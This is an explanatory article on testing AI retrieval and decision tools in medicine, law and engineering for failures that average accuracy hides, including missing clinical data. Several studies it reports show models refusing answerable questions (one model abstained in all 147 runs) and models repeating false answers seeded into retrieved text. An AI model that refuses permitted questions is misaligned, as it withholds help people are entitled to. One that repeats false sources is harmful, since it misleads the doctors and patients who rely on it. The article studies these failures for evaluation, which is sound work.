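# Testing AI retrieval and decision tools for the failures that average accuracy hides

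## What average accuracy tells you about a tool, and what it assumes

An assistive AI tool gives information or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors use such tools to read scans and look up guidelines, lawyers to find precedents, engineers to check specifications, and plant operators to work out why an alarm has gone off. The quality of a tool is usually measured by its accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right in a test set (a fixed collection of cases with known answers). Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that scores on fixed tests, which began as a way to steer research, are now used in marketing material, procurement guidelines and decisions about whether to release a product.

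Accuracy is an average over many cases, but a person uses the tool on one case at a time. A tool can score well over a thousand cases and still be wrong more often than right on the kind of case that person has.

### Two kinds of tool, and one case

A retrieval tool finds documents relevant to a question and uses them to answer it. A decision tool takes the facts of a case and returns a judgement, such as a probable diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended action. With either kind of tool, a person normally makes the final decision. *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy* (Natali, Campagner and Cabitza, 2024) describes full automation as the exception in practice.

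Most retrieval tools built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave a language model a separate store of text to search, in addition to what it had learned in training. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a version typical of current industrial practice. Their system first cuts the documents into short passages. For each question, a search step fetches the passages closest to it in meaning, a second model reorders them and drops the weaker ones, and the language model writes an answer from the rest.

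Each step can cause a bad answer. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the cutting step removed the sentence about a company's new online booking platform, and the system replied that the documents did not specify the platform. In another, the system named the wrong defendant as having the longer prison sentence because the passage giving the other defendant's eight-year sentence ranked too low to reach the model.

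In an invented case involving both kinds of tool, an elderly man comes to an emergency department after a fall in which he hit his head. He feels fine. He takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding inside the skull more likely, but his medication list hasn't arrived from another clinic. The doctor uses the hospital's retrieval tool to check whether a patient without symptoms needs a scan, and the electronic record passes the man's details to a decision tool that estimates the risk of a bleed. The retrieval tool's answer is that no scan is needed, the decision tool's estimate is low, and the doctor sends him home.

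Several things went wrong here, or may have. The record lacked the patient's blood thinner, so the decision tool scored him as healthier than he was. The hospital's guideline has a paragraph on blood thinners, but the search step fetched only the general rule. The developers may have tested the decision tool on younger patients, at a hospital where medication lists always arrive. The screen showed "low risk" just as it would for a patient with a full record, although the tool could have reported that it had no medication list. The doctor had taken over the patient ten minutes earlier with six others waiting, and on a quieter night she might have asked what pills he took. Fixing any one of these problems might have kept him in the hospital. The accuracy figures the hospital saw when it bought the tools do not distinguish between them.

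### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and abstention

For a tool that looks for a problem, such as a bleed, a crack or a faulty clause, accuracy combines sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the problem that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the problem that it correctly passes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head-injury patients have a bleed. A tool that calls every patient safe is right about 950 of them, so its accuracy is 95%, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

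Real tools show milder versions of this. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested language models that check written engineering requirements for faults. Their median accuracy ranged from 0.38 on whether a requirement is correct to 0.85 on whether it is appropriate. On some criteria, accuracy was high largely because the models passed fault-free requirements. An engineer who buys a checker to find faults would want accuracy on faulty and fault-free requirements reported separately.

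A tool can also abstain, meaning that it does not answer or says that it lacks what it needs. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count "I don't know", "I am not sure" and replies that point out a problem with the question as abstentions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the abstention rate, which is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A tool that refuses everything gets a perfect score on this measure, so a second number is needed, as with sensitivity and specificity. The paper also uses the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

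In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. They then replaced each right answer with another wrong one and asked again. When the right answer was listed, the models abstained in 0% to 63% of responses. Removing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra, which abstained most often, went from 63.0% to 74.1%, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol went from 0.2% to 2.1%. Astra was also the most accurate when it did answer, so a buyer who looked only at that accuracy would miss that it abstained most of the time even when the right answer was listed. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic specialist reviewed them, so some of the "right" answers may be wrong. The differences between models are large enough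 that this probably doesn't change the overall findings.

### From "accurate on average" to "safe to rely on"

A hospital that reads "92% accurate" and tells its staff to rely on the tool has made an inference, and the inference needs more than the 92%. It also needs these to be true:

1. The search finds the right documents (for tools that search).
2. The facts of the case are there when the tool runs.
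3. The cases in use resemble the cases in the test.
4. The tool gives some signal when it may be wrong.
5. The person catches the errors that remain, even when rushed.

An ordinary test can leave most of this unchecked. Whoever writes the test questions usually supplies the facts, and often draws the cases from the same source as the training data. Natali and colleagues warn that results mislead when the test data don't match the real mix of cases or are too similar to the training data. Most tests also leave out the person using the tool. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count up to December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people and systems interact.

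Testing a model without the people who will use it can hide a large gap in performance. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models for help did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, who could use whatever they would use at home, did better than the people using the models.

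Some of the loss came from what users typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Users also failed to carry correct suggestions into their final answers. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were a poor guide to how users would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. The 34.5% figure is not a reliable estimate for hospitals, because the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind today's and lay people acting out a scenario are not doctors. But nobody could have predicted that figure from the models' own scores, and hospitals face the same problem.

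Even a correct answer may lead to a bad action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial plants. It describes a model that correctly spots a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but then recommends a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. The framework therefore scores the diagnosis and the proposed action separately, and counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor. A test that accepts only a diagnosis would mark these careful answers as failures. The framework covers two model plants so far and has not yet been shown to work more widely.

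### A tool that is right 92% of the time

Suppose that 90% of a tool's cases are complete and familiar, and that it gets 97% of those right. In the other 10% something is missing or unusual, and there it gets 47% right. Its average is

0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.47 = 0.873 + 0.047 = 0.92

The tool makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases. It makes 27 of them in the 900 ordinary cases and 53 in the other 100, where a coin toss between two options would do slightly better.

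You can't tell from average accuracy alone whether a tool does much worse on some kinds of case. A tool that is right 92% of the time on every kind of case has the same average as one that is always right on the ordinary 90% of cases and right on only a fifth of the other 10%. With an average of 92%, accuracy on that 10% could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

The average also depends on the mix of cases. If the same tool is used on a ward where 30% of cases arrive incomplete or unusual, its average accuracy drops to 82%, even though the tool hasn't changed. *Words or Deeds?* (2026), a study of language models that predict what people will decide, reports both effects in real data. Gains on statements that people later acted on offset losses on statements that they didn't, so the overall score looked fine. A different mix of the two could have changed that score even if performance within each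 group had stayed the same.

A 50-point gap keeps the arithmetic clear, but it is larger than the best-known measured gaps. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases that the labels did not distinguish, a problem they called hidden stratification. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises developers to test each relevant subset separately and to make each one large enough to give a meaningful result.

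Accuracy on the group of cases where a tool is weak is hard to measure. If that group is a tenth of a 500-case test set, it has 50 cases, and a measured accuracy of 47% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Someone also has to know which cases belong in the group, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the labels developers have often don't match the subsets where imaging tools fail.

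Clustered errors can be easier to manage than scattered ones if someone has found the cluster. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems with equal accuracy, one of which fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and the other on a different set each run. Developers can debug the predictable one or put guardrails around it. In the example here, if the tool could recognise the weak tenth of cases and abstain on them, it would answer the other 90% and get 97% of those right.

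### What averages are good for

Averages are still useful. They are cheap to produce, or at least they used to be. Weidinger and colleagues recall that anyone could run the older language tests on a laptop within a few hours, whereas running HELM, a broad suite of tests, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone. Averages also let people compare tools on the same footing, and Weidinger and colleagues credit leaderboards with pointing researchers in a shared direction. But a single score fixes how much each group of cases counts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that if two methods lead on different groups, some other weighting will reverse their ranking. A count of errors also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a missed bleed.

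The best argument for average accuracy is that it often correlates with other things people care about. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. The newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, and they broke fewer rules. The researchers also accept that a system which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, which is the last premise on the list above. A poor average is usually reason enough to drop a tool, but a tool that scores well still needs proper testing.

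Better models may reduce this problem more slowly than their accuracy suggests. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a model that is never wrong has no weak tenth, but over the 24 months of releases they studied, accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score, which combines consistency across repeated runs, robustness to rephrasing and faults, and the quality of stated confidence. On the general assistant tasks, the models' confidence got no better at separating their successes from their failures, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The study tested agents carrying out tasks by themselves on two benchmarks, so the finding may not apply directly to tools that only advise.

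Evidence on abstention supports the same conclusion. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at abstaining, and that training models to reason step by step made their answers more accurate but made them worse at abstaining. The models it tested are now old, but the Arctic results come from current ones. *K-Bench* (2026) rates the best system on real requests from scientists as borderline acceptable on average, with a tail of largely unsolved tasks. It recommends studying the failures instead of the pooled mean.

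If the tool in the example made half as many errors, its average accuracy would be 96%. It could reach that average by being right on every complete, familiar case and on 60% of the others. All 40 of its errors per 1,000 cases would then occur where a fact is missing or the patient is unusual. The doctor would have seen it get hundreds of ordinary cases right, which would give her little practice in doubting it. She may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. A test of the tool alone cannot measure how many of the 40 errors she would catch.

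## When the tool retrieves nothing, the wrong passage or a false one

The man who hit his head went home partly because the hospital's retrieval tool fetched the general rule on scans and missed the paragraph on blood thinners. The tool could instead have fetched nothing useful, or the right paragraph from an edition of the guideline that the hospital had replaced. Any of these failures can lead to the same confident advice. In tests so far, language models told to abstain usually do so when the retrieved text doesn't answer the question, but they often repeat a wrong answer when the text contains one.

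### What fails at each step

Leung and colleagues sort retrieval errors into 16 types, covering every stage from splitting up the documents to writing the answer, but leave out faults in the documents themselves. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) describes four such faults that build up without anyone meaning harm. An old figure stays in place after a policy changes. Someone mistypes a number, or a scanner misreads it. Off-topic text piles up as people add to documents and never prune them. Two sources state the same fact differently.

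Splitting documents into passages can separate a fact from the words that identify it. Leung and colleagues tested a system with the question of why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer used "the country" instead of the name, so the search step gave it a low score and did not retrieve it. Passages that are too long cause a different problem because they mix topics. The documents had no answer to a question about how a cleaning company safeguards its assets, but the system built one from text about general business risks inside a long passage.

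The search step can find passages for only part of a question. For a question about the financing of two companies, all the top passages were about only one of them. Ranking can then promote the wrong text. When asked for a company's stock exchange, the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because highly ranked passages mentioned New York, although the documents never mentioned the company's exchange.

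The model can write a bad answer even when given suitable passages. In one example, it mixed up the facts about two defendants. In another, the documents contained nothing about a company's fundraising in December 2018, but the system replied that the company had raised no funds, which a reader would mistake for a finding.

It is harder to say which step causes the most errors. The system got 832 of 3,108 English questions wrong, and the researchers labelled 377 of those errors by hand according to the earliest step that had failed. They attributed 43% to search, 25% to writing the answer, 20% to cutting and 12% to ranking. Their automatic classifier, run on all 832 errors, most often attributed them to writing the answer (33%). Its choice of step matched the human label only 58% of the time, so its finer counts are rough. Those counts still suggest that invention is a small part of the problem,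 with 34 errors attributed to fabricated content and 178 to misreading the passages.

Leung and colleagues then cut the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model. Errors fell from 832 to 534. All of the improvement came in the steps before the model writes its answer, and errors in writing the answer rose from 272 to 288. Better retrieval is worth having, but it didn't reduce the model's misreading of the passages. On a second set of questions, whose makers had prepared self-contained passages by hand, the classifier found no cutting errors. A buyer who tests a tool only on passages like these won't see the errors it may make when it cuts up a 90-page manual.

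### Four states of the retrieved text

The person reading an answer usually can't see which step failed. The model's behaviour depends on the text that reaches it, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) separates four states of that text. Suppose the doctor asks whether a patient on blood thinners needs a scan after a fall, even if they have no symptoms.

| State | Text that reaches the model | Right response |
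|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The current paragraph on blood thinners | Answer |
| Partly relevant | That paragraph, plus others on sports injuries and on children | Answer |
| Missing | Paragraphs on head injury, none of which mentions blood thinners | Abstain |
| Misleading | A paragraph from an old edition, which wrongly says that no scan is needed | Abstain |

When the text that answers a question is missing, the search step usually still returns the closest passages it can find. For a question about head injury, for example, the model gets several paragraphs on head injury that share most of the question's vocabulary but don't contain the answer. Misleading text is even harder to detect, because an outdated paragraph can be clear, complete and exactly on topic, and the search step scores passages for relevance, not for truth.

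### "Is there enough here to answer?" and "is it true?"

The usual safeguard is to have the model check that the retrieved text has enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and its retrieved text as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the text. "Plausible" here only means that the answer is of the right kind. If the question is where someone was born, the text must supply a place, but the place can be wrong.

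Joren and colleagues deliberately let a text pass their check even if the answer it gives is wrong, because a tool in use has no answer key. The check needs only the question and the text. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases without seeing the right answers. An older kind of check tests whether the text supports a given answer, so it doesn't help a tool that is still looking for one.

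The definition of sufficiency treats contradictory or inconclusive text as insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the country clear. A sufficiency check can therefore expose a false passage if another retrieved passage disagrees with it, but not if the false passage is on its own. To catch that, the tool has to compare the passage with something outside the retrieved text, such as a second source, the date of the document or what the model learned in training.

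Whether a passage is sufficient context also depends on how the person words the question. If the doctor doesn't mention the patient's blood thinner, the general rule is sufficient context, but the answer is still wrong for this patient.

*Sufficient Context* tested models that are now old, so its rates are of historical interest, but it showed early on that models can abstain less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o barely changed. The models also correctly answered 35–62% of questions when the context was insufficient. Sometimes they could answer from training, sometimes the text filled a gap in what they had learned, and on yes-or-no questions a guess is right half the time.

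A tool that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would lose all those right answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence to decide when to answer. This raised the share of the models' answers that were right by 2–10%.

### The same questions with good, missing and misleading text

Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, tests whether an instruction to abstain works as well for misleading text as for missing text. It asks a model the same question several times and changes only the five accompanying passages. With supportive text, all five passages contain the answer. With partly relevant text, three contain it and two are near misses from the search step. With missing text, all five are near misses.

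To test misleading text, Setiawan took a passage containing the right answer, replaced that answer with a wrong one of the same type, and put the altered passage among four near misses. For example, a passage that gave 16 March 2017 as the date of Mount Etna's last eruption now gave 16 March 1997, much as an outdated page would. These are seeded errors, mistakes that testers introduce on purpose.

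The questions came from two standard collections, 500 from each. Natural Questions mostly asks for single facts, while HotpotQA requires combining facts from more than one passage. A clean swap was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and can run on one consumer graphics card.

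Two error rates summarise the results. The rate of answering when one should abstain is

questions the model answers ÷ all questions with missing (or misleading) text

and the rate of needless abstention is

questions the model abstains on ÷ questions it has shown it can answer

The first is 100% minus the abstention rate from the previous section, and Setiawan computes it separately for missing and misleading text. Unlike the over-abstention rate, the second covers only questions that the model got right with supportive text and a plain instruction to abstain, so a model isn't penalised for abstaining on a question it would have got wrong.

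With a plain instruction to abstain if the text doesn't contain enough information, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers based on misleading evidence, 63% repeated the wrong answer that Setiawan had swapped in.

The 41.6% is an average over three models and two collections, and the rates varied widely. The models answered about 63% of the misleadingItems on average in Natural Questions and 20% in HotpotQA. Llama answered 150 of the 202 in Natural Questions (74.3%), while Phi answered 13.6% of those in HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that when an answer depends on several linked facts, changing one leaves a visible mismatch with the others. If that is right, errors are most likely to go unnoticed in simple, self-contained statements, such as a dose, a date or a torque setting.

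Telling the models to reason step by step about whether the text was sufficient hardly helped. It cut the rate on misleading text to 37.8% but raised needless abstention on partly relevant text from 8.7% to 11.5%. This fits the definition above, under which a misleading passage is sufficient, so a model that reasons well about sufficiency should answer.

### What a second check gains and costs

Setiawan also tried two checks that compare the retrieved text with the model's memory. In both, the model answers first from the text and then without it. If it abstains without the text, or answers with a confidence below 50 out of 100, the tool keeps the answer from the text. Otherwise, the first check compares the two answers and abstains unless their wording largely agrees. The second uses a separate model to test whether any retrieved passage contradicts the answer from memory, and abstains if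 one does.

| Method | Answered with misleading text | Needless abstention with supportive text | Answered with supportive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% | 78.5% |
| Compare the two answers | 13.3% | 49.8% | 33.4% |
| Look for a contradiction | 14.0% | 31.0% | 54.7% |

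Both checks cut the rate on misleading text by about two thirds, but they also made the models abstain on a third to a half of the questions they could have answered with good text. With partly relevant text, which a working search step often returns, the models abstained on more than half under either check.

The 0% for the plain instruction is true by definition, since the method fixes which questions count as answerable. It doesn't show that adding the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions across the three models, even though the models had supportive text in every case. Of those 378 answers, 173 had been right. Anyone using this pair of rates should also report the overall share of questions answered.

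The checks did so much harm because the models' memories were poor. Without any text, the models answered only 12.0% of the swappable questions correctly, yet when they did answer from memory, they reported an average confidence of 91.4 out of 100. So the check often compared a good passage with a confident wrong answer and rejected the passage. It could also accept a misleading passage if the model's memory contained the same mistake.

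To test how much the model's memory was responsible, Setiawan reran the contradiction check for one model on Natural Questions, replacing the remembered answer with the right one. Needless abstention with supportive text fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the rate on misleading text stayed at about 7%. Tools in use don't have the right answer, but the result suggests that checking against a reliable outside source would help more than a better prompt. This wouldn't fix everything, because the model still refused 58.3% of answerable questions when the text was only partly relevant. Setiawan leaves a second, independent search to future work.

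In a sample of 200 swaps, 13% made little sense (one passage had Indonesia in conflict with the Samuel Adams Brewery), but leaving them out barely changed the results. A more important limit is that no passage contradicted the false one. A hospital's files may well contain the current guideline as well as the old one, and a tool that retrieved both might detect the conflict. The models are also small, and a hospital today could buy a much stronger one, so it would be wrong to treat 41.6% as a forecast.

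### Ordinary document errors and larger models

*RAGSTRESS* covers larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Yang and colleagues took four-option exam questions from 57 subjects and turned each question into a short reference article that states the right option. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 faulty versions of each article, using the four kinds of document fault at three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious). With the clean articles, this made a store of 182,546 documents.

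Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions. One condition had no retrieval, one used only clean documents, and one searched the whole mixed store. The other 12 each used one kind of fault at one severity. Nothing in the instructions suggested that a document might be wrong. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three severities where they apply.

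| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic text added | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Wrong digit | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction added | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| False answer | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
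| Whole mixed store | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

With clean documents, which state the answer outright, the five models scored almost the same. This mostly shows that all five can copy the answer. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, retrieving clean documents raised accuracy from 42.3% to 98.6%. When the documents gave a false answer, its accuracy fell to about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. All five models did worse with a false document than with no document.

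Off-topic text did little harm because the right answer was still there. Wrong digits lowered scores by 3.5 to 10 points. This small drop may understate the harm in practice, because a mistyped number in these articles left the label of the right option intact, so a model could still pick the right letter. A doctor reading a dose or an engineer reading a pressure limit has no such label to use.

A model's accuracy without retrieval was a poor guide to its accuracy with false documents. Qwen3-32B beat Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points without retrieval but trailed it by 45 points when the documents were false. Opus scored about what it would have scored from memory alone, while Qwen scored 29.9% when it would have scored 83.1% from memory. A buyer could not tell these two models apart by testing them only with clean documents.

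With contradictions, the models had more information to use, because each article contained both the right answer and a wrong one. Opus 4.6 handled most of these and still did better than it did with no documents, but the other four models did worse than they did with none. Severity had less effect than one might expect, and moderate contradictions lowered accuracy more than subtle or obvious ones. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got 41.1% right with moderate contradictions and about 56% with either of the other two kinds. Nobody checked the severity labels against human judgement, so this pattern may come from how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the contradictions. Even so, it is a reason for testers not to rely on blatant errors alone.

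In the mixed store, about 79% of the passages fetched were faulty, yet accuracy ranged from 75% to 95%. Only one of the four kinds of fault, the false answer, removes the document's statement of which option is right, which helps explain the high accuracy. As Yang and colleagues point out, the mixed figure doesn't measure the worst case. Sonnet scored 82.4% in the mixed store, but it coped very well with some faults and got about half the questions wrong with others.

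*RAGSTRESS* shares some of GRAB-RAG's limits. One model wrote all the errors, two of the five models tested come from the same company as that model, and the exam questions are probably in the models' training data. *RAGSTRESS* also gave the models no option to abstain. Its scoring took the first letter from A to D in each reply, so a reply that objected to the document could still be scored as an answer. GRAB-RAG measured abstention in small models and *RAGSTRESS* measured accuracy in larger ones, so neither shows how often a strong model would abstain if its only relevant passage were false. The Opus results give some reason to expect fewer wrong answers than from the small models, but a quarter of Opus's answers were wrong when the documents were wrong, and a hospital can't assume that it would have abstained on those questions if given the option.

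### When abstaining is the mistake

A tool can also rely too strictly on its documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, giving it three passages that were true but irrelevant to the question. The model was told to answer only from the passages, and it abstained in all 147 runs. When given no passages and told to answer from its own knowledge, it got 83.7% right.

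The model also did worse when retrieval worked normally. It got 77.6% right with passages that the search step had chosen for the question, compared with 83.7% without any text, and it abstained in 12.2% of runs. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without any text, but replied "Not enough information" with the retrieved text. The study used one small model and 37 different questions about well-known facts, and the instructions differed between the two conditions, so the six-point gap is uncertain, while the universal abstention is much clearer.

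Whether that abstention is a failure depends on what the tool is for. By Setiawan's standard, the model behaved perfectly, because a tool should abstain when its text doesn't support an answer. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way of training models to abstain, also considers whether the model can answer from its training. If it can and the retrieved text is no help, *ERA* counts "I don't know" as an error. If neither source has the answer, the model should abstain, and *ERA* trains it to avoid even the right answer, on the grounds that it would be a lucky guess.

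The choice of standard makes little difference for misleading text. Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading question as a failure, even if it is right, but only 4.3% of those answers were right across all five methods. For irrelevant text, the choice of standard can turn a perfect score into a very poor one.

Setiawan's standard suits a hospital guideline tool better. A doctor who asks what the guideline recommends needs an answer she can trace to the guideline, and a model's general medical knowledge is a poor substitute, even if it is often right. But "not enough information" is unhelpful to an engineer who wants the melting point of copper. A tool could also answer from memory and say that it found no supporting document. Neither standard covers that reply, so testers who want it need to decide in advance how to score it.

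### Testing a tool in use

Researchers built the systems in these studies themselves and controlled every passage, which people who buy a tool can seldom do. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, assessed leading AI legal research tools already on the market. Leung and colleagues cite it as evidence that retrieval systems in use still make errors. They also object that studies focused on hallucination miss many other kinds of failure. How much an audit misses depends on how broad its definition of hallucination is. An audit that counted only invented content would have found few of the errors in Leung and colleagues' own system, where incomplete retrieval and misread passages were far more common than invention.

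A hospital that runs a tool on its own guidelines can recreate the four states of retrieved text with fairly little work. For each of 100 questions, testers run the tool once with the current paragraph in the store, once with that paragraph removed and once with it replaced by the previous edition's version. For this last run they should choose questions on which the two editions differ. An old edition makes a good seeded error because nobody has to invent it and the same mistake could easily happen in normal use. Adding passages on neighbouring topics recreates the partly relevant state. If the tool logs the passages it fetches, testers can also see whether a wrong answer came from the search or the model.

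A law firm can't remove a judgment from a supplier's database, but it can still test how the tool handles outdated and missing material. It can ask about points on which a later court has overruled an earlier one, and about matters the database doesn't cover. If the tool answers badly, the firm will have to infer which step failed.

Results for missing and misleading text should be reported separately. Suppose the hospital's tool answers 4 of the 100 questions when the paragraph is gone and 60 when it is out of date. Pooled, that is 64 answers in 200 cases where the tool should have abstained, or 32%. A manager who saw only the 32% might ask the supplier for a stricter instruction to abstain, which in GRAB-RAG did little for misleading text. The separate figures show that most of these failures come from outdated paragraphs, which someone could start to fix by deleting old editions from the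 document store.

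## When facts about the case are missing

Even if a hospital deleted every outdated guideline, it could still send home the man who hit his head, because his medication list hasn't arrived and no reference document records that he takes a blood thinner. To find out, someone has to ask him, phone the other clinic or wait for the list.

Missing data are facts about the case that the tool doesn't have when it runs. Perhaps nobody did the test, the result is still pending, someone left the field blank, or nobody asked the question. All four can give the tool the same input. *Development of risk prediction models to predict urine culture growth*, a plan for a tool in emergency departments, notes that hospital records don't show whether a missing diagnosis was never made or was made but not recorded. The tool's developers have to assume that unrecorded past illnesses never happened.

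Gaps like these are normal. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* reports that missing values in health records often outnumber recorded ones. Even in intensive care, where staff measure a great deal, the liver measurement was missing for 27.7% of patients on the first day, according to *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*.

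### Three kinds of gap

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that makes data go missing. Statisticians still use his three classes, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a weighing scale:

- **Missing completely at random:** every case has the same chance of a gap. The scale's batteries run out.
- **Missing at random:** the chance of a gap depends only on facts that someone has recorded. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the records show which surface it stood on.
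- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a gap depends on something unrecorded, which may be the missing value itself. The scale fails more often with heavy objects.

*Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* writes the classes as probabilities. M is 1 if a value is missing, X is the recorded data and Y the unrecorded data:

Completely at random: P(M | X, Y) = P(M)

At random: P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X)

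Not at random: P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X)

The term "missing at random" is confusing because the gaps can follow a strong pattern, as long as the recorded facts explain it. A tool can then estimate the missing values from those facts. But if a scale fails on heavy objects, the same method will underestimate the missing weights, and the recorded weights alone won't reveal the error. Testers therefore have to find out from staff why fields are left blank.

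### What a blank can tell you

A doctor orders a test for a reason, so the absence of a test can be informative. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, patients who had the test ordered had different odds of surviving three years from patients who didn't, whatever the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

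A missing test result can suggest that the value was normal, that it was abnormal, or nothing about the patient at all. Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, give examples from their own hospital laboratory. If a patient has no result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, the value was probably normal, because doctors have no reason to check it in a patient without a fever. If a patient with shingles has no antibody result, the value was probably abnormal, because the rash made the test unnecessary. A result missing in the middle of the night may only mean that the laboratory was closed.

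A missing value can also mean different things in different places. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model* compared intensive care registries. In one, the researchers treated missing values as normal because they assumed the doctors had thought them normal. In another, they estimated the missing values because the registry's intensive care units might not have had the resources to run the tests.

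### What tools do with a gap

When a fact is missing, a tool can fill in a typical value. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a tool that calculated a patient's risk of nausea after surgery. It did so while the patient was under anaesthetic, when the doctor could no longer ask for missing facts. The paper recommends estimating the missing value from what the record does contain, rather than using the average for all patients or leaving that predictor out.

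Another option is a missingness flag, an extra field that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* gives the example of bilirubin, a blood test of liver function. With a flag, a model can learn that patients who didn't get the test differ from those who did. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* warns that this works only while the reasons values are missing stay the same. If doctors learn that the tool uses bilirubin and start ordering the test for everyone, the flag no longer means what it meant in the training data.

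Many scoring tools score a missing value as if it were normal. Language models have no fixed rule for missing values, so the same model may assume a value in one case and ask for it or abstain in the next.

### How "not measured" becomes "low risk"

CHADS₂ is a stroke risk score for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Suppose a 78-year-old woman once had a stroke, but the hospital that treated her hasn't sent its notes.

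| Item | Points | Her record | Blank read as "no" | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Aged 75 or over | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier stroke or mini-stroke | 2 | Blank | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **1** | **3** |

A tool that reads the patient's blank stroke history as "no" puts her below the high-risk threshold. A doctor who sees only "1, not high risk" can't tell her from a woman of the same age who has never had a stroke.

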